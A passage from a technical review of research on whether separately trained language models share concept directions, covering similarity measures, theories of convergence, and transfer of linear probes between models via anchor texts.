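This is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 when they are proportional. The averages here are already zero. In model E, the similarities of the positive film review to the four reviews, in the order of the table, are 10, 8, −8 and −10. In model F, they are 10, −8, 8 and −10. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so one row is enough to work out the score:

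CKA = (100 − 64 − 64 + 100) / (100 + 64 + 64 + 100) = 72/328 = 0.22

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores the sizes of the similarities and compares only which texts are closest:

mNN = (1/n) Σ |N_E(i) ∩ N_F(i)| / k

Here n is the number of texts, and N_E(i) and N_F(i) are the sets of the k texts closest to text i in E and F. With k = 1, the closest text to the positive film review is the negative film review in E and the positive restaurant review in F. The closest texts differ in the same way for the other three reviews, so the score is 0.

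Both measures first compare texts within each model, so the two models can have different widths, and rotating either model's representations doesn't change the scores. Models A and B from the earlier example would have a CKA of 1.

### Inflated scores

In 2026, several groups disputed how much of the reported convergence was real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider and deeper models get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common.

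Width inflates CKA because unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions. The largest entries in each table are then on the diagonal, where each text's vector is multiplied by itself, so the two tables look similar regardless of what the models have learned. With 1,024 texts and 4,096 random coordinates in each model, CKA is roughly 4,096/(4,096 + 1,024) = 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. Width does not inflate the nearest-neighbour score, whose expected value for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,024 texts.

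If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, having more layers inflates the score on any similarity measure. For models with 32 and 48 layers, they are picking the highest of 1,536 scores, some of which will be high by chance.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts in one model, so that row 1 of its data no longer referred to the same text as row 1 of the other's, and recomputed the score. They repeated this hundreds of times and took as a threshold τ the value that only 5% of the scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

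s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0. When they reported the best score over all layers, they also took the best score over all layers after each shuffle.

They then repeated the comparison of language and vision models on 204 pairs, with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. The third measure, Procrustes, rotates one set of activations to fit the other and scores the remaining error.

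| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their local neighbourhoods grow more alike but their global arrangements do not. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. All 204 model pairs were still more similar than chance on both local and global measures. The models also matched in which items were neighbours, but not in exactly how close those neighbours were.

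### Relations and distances

The last finding suggests a different reading of the table. Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA is global and depends on the sizes of similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two properties by building a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share.

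On the same 204 pairs, this score held up after calibration and generally rose with capability, much as the nearest-neighbour score did. You et al. conclude that relational agreement extends to global structure. However, the "local" and "global" measures overlap substantially, because the link from an item to its nearest neighbour is always part of the minimum spanning tree, and such links make up more than half of the tree. This overlap may help explain the rank correlation of 0.97 between the two scores across the model pairs. The remaining links connect separate clusters, so the result is some evidence of agreement beyond immediate neighbours, but not of agreement on the whole layout.

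You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ now sets the tolerance for disagreement between them. If the lengths are 1 and 1.1, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost 0 at τ = 0.01. At these settings, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score to 83%, 35% and 6%. Some fall was inevitable, because a smaller τ penalises the same mismatch more. More importantly, the rise with capability also flattened. Still, the percentages are roughly consistent with the lengths of shared links differing by 15 to 20% on average. That would rule out an exact match, but many concept directions could survive distortion of that size.

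### Language models compared with one another

All 204 pairs in this dispute consist of a language model and a vision model. The evidence for pairs of language models is stronger. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for each model's nearest neighbours in larger pools of data. OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 shared 13.5% of their 10 nearest neighbours in a pool of 1,024 images and captions, but 0.8% in a pool of 15 million, because the larger pool contained closer matches for each model, and these usually differed between the two. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input still shared 35 to 62% in the larger pools. One of these pairs, OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B, comes from a single family, but the paper also compared six language models across families. Given captions of images from the same category, these models ranked the distances between captions almost identically,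 with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) made the broadest comparison of language models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, using 23 base models from six families: Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia. In one test, they placed about 300 words in the same prompt and compared how each model arranged the words. In another, they used 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words and compared how each model arranged the occurrences of a single word.

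Hu and colleagues compared layers at the same fraction of each model's depth and found that CKA was above 0.7 at nearly all depths for most pairs of models. Inflation from width cannot explain this result, because they used a version of CKA that corrects for it. Word statistics alone cannot explain it either. The models' representations were more similar to one another than to those of Word2Vec or GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector, and they became less similar when words were shuffled among the prompts. The result is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who questioned whether language models become more like *vision* models as they improve.

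### Do steps between texts point the same way?

The difference in means equals the average step from a text without the concept to a text with it, over all such pairs. For concept directions, it therefore matters most whether the step from one text to another points the same way in two models.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested this in 25 vision models and 19 language models, the latter from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families. For each pair of models, they reduced the activations to a common number of dimensions, rescaled every direction to have equal variance, and fitted one rotation. On items they had not used for the fit, they compared two cosines:

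single item: cos(a_i, b_i)

step between items: cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j)

Here a_i and b_i are the two models' activations for item i. For concepts such as "dog" and "cat", the average cosine between two language models was 0.36 for single items and 0.91 for steps. For image captions, the averages were 0.36 and 0.73. The cosine for steps was close to zero in untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training.

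Constant offsets between models help explain the gap between 0.36 and 0.91. Suppose two texts have activations (4, 1) and (4, −1) in one model, and (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) in another after the rotation. The step from the second text to the first is (0, 2) in both models, so the steps have a cosine of 1, but the two activations for the first text have a cosine of −0.88. The models disagree only by a constant offset, which cancels when we subtract one text's activation from the other's. Shang and colleagues restored each model's average activation before comparing single items, so such offsets lowered the single-item score. The same offsets would put a transferred probe's cut-off in the wrong place, as in the earlier example of model D, but would not change the probe's direction.

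The 0.91 figure also depends on the rescaling, which changes cosines by stretching some directions more than others. Raw difference-in-means vectors from Llama and Gemma would not necessarily have a cosine of 0.91 after a rotation alone.

Hu and colleagues studied a different kind of step, from a word in a neutral prompt to the same word in a prompt about, say, the feelings it evokes. These steps varied widely from word to word, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of their variance. The variation had a similar structure across models, though. To predict how a word w would move in a target model B, they took a weighted average of how other words moved there:

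predicted step of w in B = Σ s_A(w, v) × (step of v in B) / Σ |s_A(w, v)|

The weight s_A(w, v) is the cosine between the steps of words w and v in the source model A. For example, if the steps of "grief" and "sorrow" are similar in Qwen, the method predicts that they will also be similar in Gemma. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source and Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B as targets, the predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights. The method needs no map between the two models' coordinates, but it needs the target's activations for the other words.

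Further training can change steps more than it changes single activations. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model to classify images, its activations for single images stayed very similar to the original model's, but the cosine for steps in the deep layers fell from 1 to 0.72. If instruction tuning has a similar effect on language models, a high similarity score for single texts would not guarantee that the base and tuned models have the same directions.

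### Agreement depends on depth

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) applies the nearest-neighbour measure to language models and supports comparing layers at matching depths. But studies disagree about which depths match best. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared four small transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) and one Mamba model. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts, averaged each model's activations over all tokens in each text, and calculated the rank correlation between the models' tables of distances.

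The average correlation was at least 0.90 before the first layer, as expected, since the models received the same words. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network and rose back to about 0.65 at the final layer. There, two models agreed on a text's nearest neighbour 32% of the time on one set of texts and 41% on the other, compared with 0.6% by chance. Pairs that included Mamba agreed less often than pairs of transformers, but far more often than chance.

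This pattern is awkward for research on concept directions, since probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. It also seems to conflict with two other results. Hu and colleagues found high CKA at most depths, and Shang and colleagues found that steps between texts agree especially well in the middle and deep layers. Different methods probably explain much of the conflict. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two directions accounted for at least 98% of the variance, so the distances between texts depended almost entirely on those two. Shang and colleagues gave all directions equal weight, and Hu and colleagues used the activation at one word instead of averaging over a whole text.

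Another test by Gabriel and colleagues supports this explanation. They mapped a text's activation from one model to another and checked whether the closest activation there belonged to the same text. In the middle layers, unrestricted linear maps found the right text 56 to 67% of the time, while rotations found it only 26 to 40% of the time. The middle layers therefore share more information than their distances suggest, but extracting it requires stretching some directions and shrinking others.

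A few unusual texts can also distort the comparison. Gabriel and colleagues measured the distances between the average activations for ten kinds of text in each model, and these distances had a correlation of 0.91 across models. Much of this correlation arose because computer code and non-English text were far from everything else in every model. Without those two kinds, the correlation was 0.81, and randomly regrouping the remaining texts gave 0.63 on average.

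### One concept within an overall score

Models E and F had a CKA of 0.22 and a nearest-neighbour score of 0, but their sentiment directions are the same. The difference in means between positive and negative reviews is (0, 2) in E and (0, 6) in F, and a probe with weights (0, 1) separates the two classes in both models. The scores are low only because topic and sentiment account for different amounts of variance in the two models. So low overall similarity between two families is not evidence that a particular concept direction differs between them.

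The reverse can also happen. Let a third model, G, have the same activations as E, except that it swaps the two restaurant reviews:

| Review | Model E | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Film, positive | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Film, negative | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Restaurant, positive | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Restaurant, negative | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

Every review has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the nearest-neighbour score is 1, and CKA is 324/328 = 0.99. But in G, the positive reviews and the negative reviews each average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and no linear probe can separate the two groups. G therefore has no sentiment direction, despite its near-perfect similarity to a model that has one.

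CKA misses this because it depends on the square of each direction's variance. In E, the variance along the topic direction is 9 times the variance along the sentiment direction, so sentiment accounts for a tenth of the total variance but only 1/(81 + 1), or about 1%, of the score. The imbalance can be much greater in real models. In the middle layers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, all the concepts outside the top two directions together accounted for at most 2% of the variance. The nearest-neighbour score can also miss a concept. "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The city of Bhopal is in Pakistan" are probably close neighbours in any model, whether or not it represents which one is true.

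Only a perfect CKA rules out such cases. It means the two tables of similarities are exactly proportional, so one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other and every direction aligns, at least for the texts tested. With a score of 0.7, or even 0.99, the models can still differ on concepts that account for little of the variance. Researchers therefore need to test truth and refusal directly, by comparing the steps from false sentences to true ones, or from harmless requests to harmful ones. Shang and colleagues compared steps for everyday concepts such as dogs and cats, but not for truth or refusal.

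## Why would separately trained models arrive at the same directions?

There are three main explanations for why separately trained models have similar concept directions. Models that predict the same next words may have to have equivalent final activations for mathematical reasons. Text may contain regularities that almost any method of learning from it would turn into directions. Or the directions may be similar because the models learned from many of the same documents, including text that other models wrote.

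All three explanations could be partly right, but they predict different patterns of agreement. If matching predictions are the cause, agreement should be strongest at the last layer and should grow as models get better at predicting text. If the regularities of text are the cause, even very simple models should have the same directions, and so should models trained on entirely different documents. If shared documents are the cause, agreement should weaken when the training documents don't overlap.

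### Models with equal predictions

As in Park and colleagues' formula for the last layer, the probability of the next word y after a context x depends on the product of two vectors:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here f(x) is the final activation, g(y) is the model's output vector for the word, and Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Pick a reference word y₀ and let u(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). Z(x) is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two probabilities:

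log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·u(y)

If two models give the same probabilities, these log-ratios must be equal too:

f₁(x)·u₁(y) = f₂(x)·u₂(y) for every x and y

Suppose that both models' activations have d coordinates. Choose d words whose vectors u₁ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Write these vectors as the rows of a square matrix U₁, and the second model's vectors for the same words as the rows of U₂. Then

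U₁ f₁(x) = U₂ f₂(x), so f₁(x) = U₁⁻¹U₂ f₂(x) = A f₂(x)

The matrix A does not depend on x, so one linear map turns all of the second model's final activations into the first model's. Statisticians call this an identifiability result because the predictions determine the representation up to a linear map.

For example, suppose the reference word is "the", and after "The film was" two models both give a log-ratio of 3 for "excellent" and 1 for "terrible". In model H, the vectors u for these words are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its activation must be (3, 1). In model J, they are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so its activation must be (2, 1). In every context, an activation of (a, b) in H corresponds to (a − b, b) in J.

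This map is not a rotation, so it can change the angle between a direction and its probe. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ by (2, −2) in H, and a probe there has weights (1, −1). In J, the direction becomes (4, −2) and the probe weights become (1, 0). The two vectors are parallel in H but 27 degrees apart in J. Even so, every linear probe on H's final activations has a counterpart in J.

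Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, state the exact conditions. The vectors f(x) and the vectors u(y) must each span all d dimensions, and the models must have the same width. They also prove a weaker result that needs none of these conditions, in which the linear map relates only the parts of the activations that affect predictions. For instance, if every u(y) has a zero in its third coordinate, the third coordinate of f(x) never affects a prediction, so its values can differ entirely between two models.

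The weaker result can cover models of different widths, such as LLaMA and Gemma, but it still assumes a common vocabulary. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, while Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so their vocabularies differ. Marconato and colleagues expect the result to extend to the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they have not proved it.

The theorem also has a consequence for linear probes. Suppose a linear probe on the final activation for a text can recover how likely the model would be to answer "yes" if next asked "Is the text written in English?" Under suitable conditions, either every model with the same predictions has such a probe or none does. This would explain why a linear direction found in one model turns up in others, but not why any model has it at all.

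### From predictions to human concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to fill that gap. They assume that hidden concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next word:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)

A model that predicts well then has to track how probable each combination of concepts is, given the context. Liu, Gong and colleagues prove that its final activation is approximately

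f(x) ≈ M log p(c|x) + b

where log p(c|x) lists the log-probabilities of all the possible combinations, and M and b are the same for every context. With only one concept, which has two values, the columns of M are opposite vectors m and −m, and the formula reduces to

f(x) ≈ m log [p/(1 − p)] + b

where p is the probability that the text is, say, positive. A text with p = 0.9 lies 2.2 m from b, and a text with p = 0.1 lies the same distance on the other side. Every change in sentiment therefore moves the activation along m, which is the concept direction.

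The proof assumes that the model matches the true probabilities of text, and that the context and next word together almost determine the concepts. It also requires a set of words, one more than the number of coordinates in the activation, each of which, on its own, implies nearly the same thing about the concepts. The set couldn't include both "excellent" and "terrible", for example, and it is unclear whether a real vocabulary has enough suitable words.

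Liu, Gong and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem with 27 binary concepts in Llama models, Pythia models and DeepSeek-R1. For each concept, they compared the difference between paired activations with the weights of a linear classifier. As the theorem predicts, the two vectors matched for the same concept and were much less similar for different concepts. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because they fitted the classifiers to the same pairs they used to compute the differences, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

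### When predictions are only close

Real models never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Nielsen and Marconato (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have dissimilar representations.

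The derivation above depends on log-ratios, which can differ greatly for very improbable words even when the KL divergence between two models is small. For example, if one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the word's log-ratio differs by about 14, but this adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result does hold if the models' log-probabilities are close for all words, including improbable ones. A small KL divergence can guarantee this in principle, but the guarantee includes a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any word. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, τ is at most 1/100,000, so the factor is at least 53 million.

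Nielsen and Marconato also found the problem in practice when they trained small image classifiers. They trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that classified pictures of birds and also represented attributes such as crest colour linearly. Students that minimised KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on them identified the attributes barely better than chance. Probes on students that matched the teacher's log-ratios came within about 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Language models have far more outputs than these classifiers, which may constrain them more. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks did learn closer distributions and more similar representations, which fits the idea that larger models converge.

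More fundamentally, the theorem covers only the last layer, as does Park and colleagues' proof. Two models can make identical predictions through different computations, so identical predictions cannot explain why directions recur in the middle layers.

### Why months form a circle

The regularities of text could affect every layer, because a model can learn them before it learns anything more complex. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with simple word-vector models of the Word2Vec type. These learn from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the models choose vectors w so that

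w_i·w_j ≈ log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

The right-hand side is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often.

For two months, this score depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and February have about the same score as November and December. An example with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, and they lie on a circle in the order of the seasons. Any other set of vectors with the same dot products is a rotated or mirrored copy. Two separately trained models that learn this table of scores will therefore have the same circle, though in different coordinates.

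With 12 months, the vectors also contain faster waves. The coordinates of month m are

a₁cos(2πm/12), a₁sin(2πm/12), a₂cos(4πm/12), a₂sin(4πm/12), …

The slower waves have larger amplitudes, so the first two coordinates dominate and the months look like a circle with small ripples. Years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve. For places, the waves run across a map in two dimensions.

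Waves also explain how a linear probe can read a date from a curve. The slowest wave broadly rises from early years to late ones, and a probe can add faster waves to it to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of wave coordinates the probe uses and D is 1 for dates and 2 for maps. Halving this bound takes twice as many coordinates for dates and four times as many for maps.

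This could explain two earlier results in Llama-2: release dates formed a curve, and Barenholtz's probes failed on continents left out of their training data. Waves that combine to form a straight line across Europe, Africa and Asia won't necessarily continue that line across the Americas.

The theory concerns word vectors, however, and Karkada and colleagues tested it in only one large language model, Gemma 2 2B, along with a text-embedding model derived from Gemma 3. The months, years and US states had roughly the predicted shapes. In Gemma 2, though, the strongest pattern among the states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, a distinction unrelated to geography.

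### Removing the evidence about months

In word vectors, the circle of months does not depend only on sentences that mention two months. If it did, small differences between corpora could destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on a table of word-pair scores for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. They set the score for every pair of months to its chance value, which removed the direct information about which months belong together. They did not retrain a language model on edited text. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, computed from the altered table, still put the months on a circle in the right order.

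The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. The circle still appeared when Karkada and colleagues kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen". In their mathematical model, the seasonal pattern gets stronger with more seasonal words, while the changes affect only the 144 entries for pairs of months, so with enough seasonal words the changes make almost no difference.

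This robustness matters for comparisons between families because developers filter and mix their data differently. As long as winter words appear near the names of winter months in each dataset, the models should learn the same arrangement of the months.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the same argument to other kinds of symmetry. It covers any set of words whose pair scores stay the same when a group of operations rearranges the words. For the months of the year, the operation moves every month forward by the same number of places. For musical chords, the operations are pitch shifts and inversions. In 371 Bach chorales, the scores for the 24 major and minor chords nearly had this symmetry, and the theory predicted chord vectors with an average cosine of 0.98 to the real ones.

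For stars and constellations, the operations are rotations of the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations of seven large language models for 188 objects. Five models had the predicted series of patterns, which starts with a sphere and continues with finer variations across it. After the best-fitting rotation, the positions on Mistral Large 2's sphere had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. The prompts asked about closeness in the sky, though, so other prompts might not produce a sphere.

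Word vectors from four old star guides also formed a rough sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But Storan and colleagues had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their word scores correlated with positions in the sky, a choice that favours the theory. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no such correlation, mostly because words for stars and constellations have other meanings there. Unlike the calendar, the layout of the sky may be something a model learns only if its training data includes books like these.

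Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry. They also acknowledge that they are assuming the theorems apply to language model activations, and that they can support this assumption only by experiment.

### The same web pages

Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo were trained on overlapping collections of text, including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. Shang and colleagues consider complete independence unattainable for models of this size, so they call models independently trained if they differ in architecture, training procedure and data selection, even if their training data includes some of the same documents.

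Their main argument against shared documents as the cause is that vision models trained on pictures and language models trained on text also represent concepts similarly. They also found shared structure between vision models trained on very different collections of images. Both comparisons suggest that models can represent everyday concepts such as dogs and cats similarly without training on identical data. The comparisons provide little evidence about truth or refusal, which have no obvious counterpart in pictures.

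Model families also share training text written by other models, such as the ChatGPT refusals mentioned earlier, which are suspected to be in several families' pretraining data. But copying a model's answers may not copy its directions. The students that minimised KL divergence learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information than sampled text, and they still lost its linear concepts. Two families that imitate ChatGPT might therefore refuse in the same words without having matching refusal directions.

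### An experiment that changes the text

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, changed the training text itself to find out which parts of it produce a representation. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, and studied the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. In all the models, these vectors contained waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The question was whether a linear probe could also read a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues graded the probes with

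κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the number of possible answers, here 10. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100%, so an accuracy of 87% gives a κ of about 85%. The table shows the results for transformers trained on different versions of the text.

| Training text | κ for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
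| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one | About 0 |

The random replacements kept the overall frequency of each number. The waves remained, so they come from frequencies alone, but a linear readout depends on the links between numbers and the surrounding text. Removing particular regularities from a corpus weakened or removed the readout, which supports the second explanation.

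Training on the same text was not enough to produce the same representations, however. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text as the transformer. It learned stronger waves, but its probes did no better than chance until the team added residual connections, which pass each layer's input forward as in a transformer. Changing the optimiser lowered the transformer's κ from 85.4% to 72.1%. When the team trained transformers only on sums of numbers up to 999, the representations differed between random seeds, even though the models had seen the same problems.

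All the text in these experiments came from one corpus, so the experiments do not show whether two models must be trained on the same documents to arrive at the same directions. A direct test would be to train identical models on separate sets of documents of the same kind, then compare their truth or sentiment directions using a map fitted on neutral text. If the directions depend on the regularities of text rather than on particular documents, they should still align.

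### Which explanation fits which concept

Place and date fit the statistical explanation best. That explanation predicts that even simple word vectors contain some geography, which they do, and it explains curves that a linear probe can read. It explains countries less well. If word scores depended only on distance, borders would not matter, yet Llama-2 encodes a place's country much more strongly than its position within the country. People probably mention two French cities together more often than a French and a German city the same distance apart.

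The statistical and predictive explanations both work reasonably well for sentiment. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hidden variables with a few distinct values produce the parallel offsets behind analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", and sentiment could be one of these variables. A review's sentiment also affects most of the words that follow, so tracking it would help a model predict them. Neither explanation accounts for why models would store sentiment at commas, although tracking it from one clause to the next would help with prediction.

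A shared truth direction is harder to explain. Word statistics can link Bhopal to India rather than Pakistan, but the link is the same when the sentence contains "not". Similarly, in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to plain sentences ranked false negated sentences above true ones. The more general truth direction in later layers needs another explanation. When the prompt asks whether a statement is correct, the fact that the models make equal predictions may explain it, because the next word is the verdict and the final activation has to contain it. After a bare sentence, truth may have little effect on the next word, so the theorem gives much less reason to expect a shared direction.

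The most plausible reason separately trained models arrive at the same refusal direction is shared training data, especially similar safety examples and replies copied from other chatbots. The identifiability theorem gives no reason to expect a base model and its tuned version to have the same refusal direction, since tuning deliberately changes what the model predicts. Models could still learn to recognize harm from ordinary text, where people write about poisons and burglary in different terms from recipes and holidays.

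None of the three explanations covers a model's knowledge of whether its own next answer will be correct. Whether it will be correct depends on what that model has learned, so the same question can need opposite labels for two models. In Kazei's results, probes for this knowledge carried over between datasets in Llama but not in Gemma or Qwen3-1.7B, as one might expect if nothing outside the model fixes the direction. Honesty poses the same problem, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and a sincere mistake from another.

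## Can a probe read another model through shared reference texts?

A probe can often work across model families if it reads how similar a text is to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors, instead of reading the raw activation. In the largest test of this method, probes moved between models kept most of their accuracy on trivia, safety and mathematics tasks. But some failed completely on models whose activations contained the relevant information.

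### Describing a text by its angles

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced anchors after observing that repeated training runs of one network put activations in different positions but kept the angles between them nearly the same. They therefore described each input x by its cosine with each of k anchors:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k)))

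Here h(x) is the activation for x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. The list has k numbers whatever the model's width, so a probe fitted to such lists can be used on any model that has processed the anchors.

Suppose model K has two coordinates and model M has three. Both process the same two anchors and the same two reviews:

| Text | Model K | Model M | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
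| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | 0° | 90° |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 1, −2) | 90° | 0° |
| Positive review | (4, 3) | (10, 11, 2) | 37° | 53° |
| Negative review | (3, 4) | (11, 10, −2) | 53° | 37° |

The raw activations differ in length between K and M, but the angles are the same. A probe that subtracts the angle to anchor 1 from the angle to anchor 2 gives the positive review 16 and the negative review −16 in both models. A researcher could fit this probe to labelled reviews in K and use it in M without labelled reviews from M.

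Moschella and colleagues tried this on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which were trained on different text. For about 20,000 words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86 after they re-expressed both sets relative to 300 randomly chosen anchor words.

The method assumes that the two models differ only in ways that preserve angles, such as a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale. If K's first coordinate were instead stretched threefold, the positive review would be at 14° and 76° to the anchors, and the negative review at 24° and 66°. The probe would score them 62 and 42. It would still rank them correctly, but it would call both positive because both scores are above zero. Real models seem to differ by some stretching, since Gabriel and colleagues found that unrestricted linear maps matched texts between middle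 layers far better than rotations did. Sadeghi and Becker use fitted linear maps, which can correct for this stretching.

### Reading every layer at once

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used anchors to move probes between language models. A probe on one layer raises the question of which layer to read in the other model. They avoided this by joining the activations from all L layers into one long vector and measuring angles between these vectors:

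g(x) = (h₁(x), …, h_L(x))

R(x) = (angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k)))

For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, while R(x) with 300 anchors has only 300. Bakker and Louizos did not rescale the layers before joining them, so layers with larger activations affect the angles more. Probes that used one layer, chosen with data from the source models, did about as well overall, so the main benefit of using every layer is not having to choose one.

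They tested three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions) and MMLU (a large collection of exam questions), with two or four options. Just before the model answered, a probe predicted either the option it would choose or the correct option.
- **Safety.** The models replied to prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies replies, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and a probe predicted the label from the activations on the reply.
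- **Mathematics.** The models solved problems from the MATH benchmark. After 128 tokens of a solution, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

Bakker and Louizos used six instruction-tuned models for trivia and safety: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Several of these solved too few MATH problems, so they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B for mathematics. Each model in a pool was the target in turn, with the others as sources. To select a source, they tested each source model's probe on the other source models and kept the probe that did best. This requires labels for several source models but none for the target.

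### How much accuracy survives

The table gives average AUROCs. The "raw" and "anchored" probes come from the target model itself. The trivia rows are for predicting the correct option.

| Task | Raw, own model | Anchored, own model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.769 |
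| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| MMLU, four options | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.943 |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| SciQ, four options | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Replacing the raw activations with angles cost little within a model, and even helped on MATH. To measure what survives the move to another model, Bakker and Louizos compared how far each AUROC is above 0.5:

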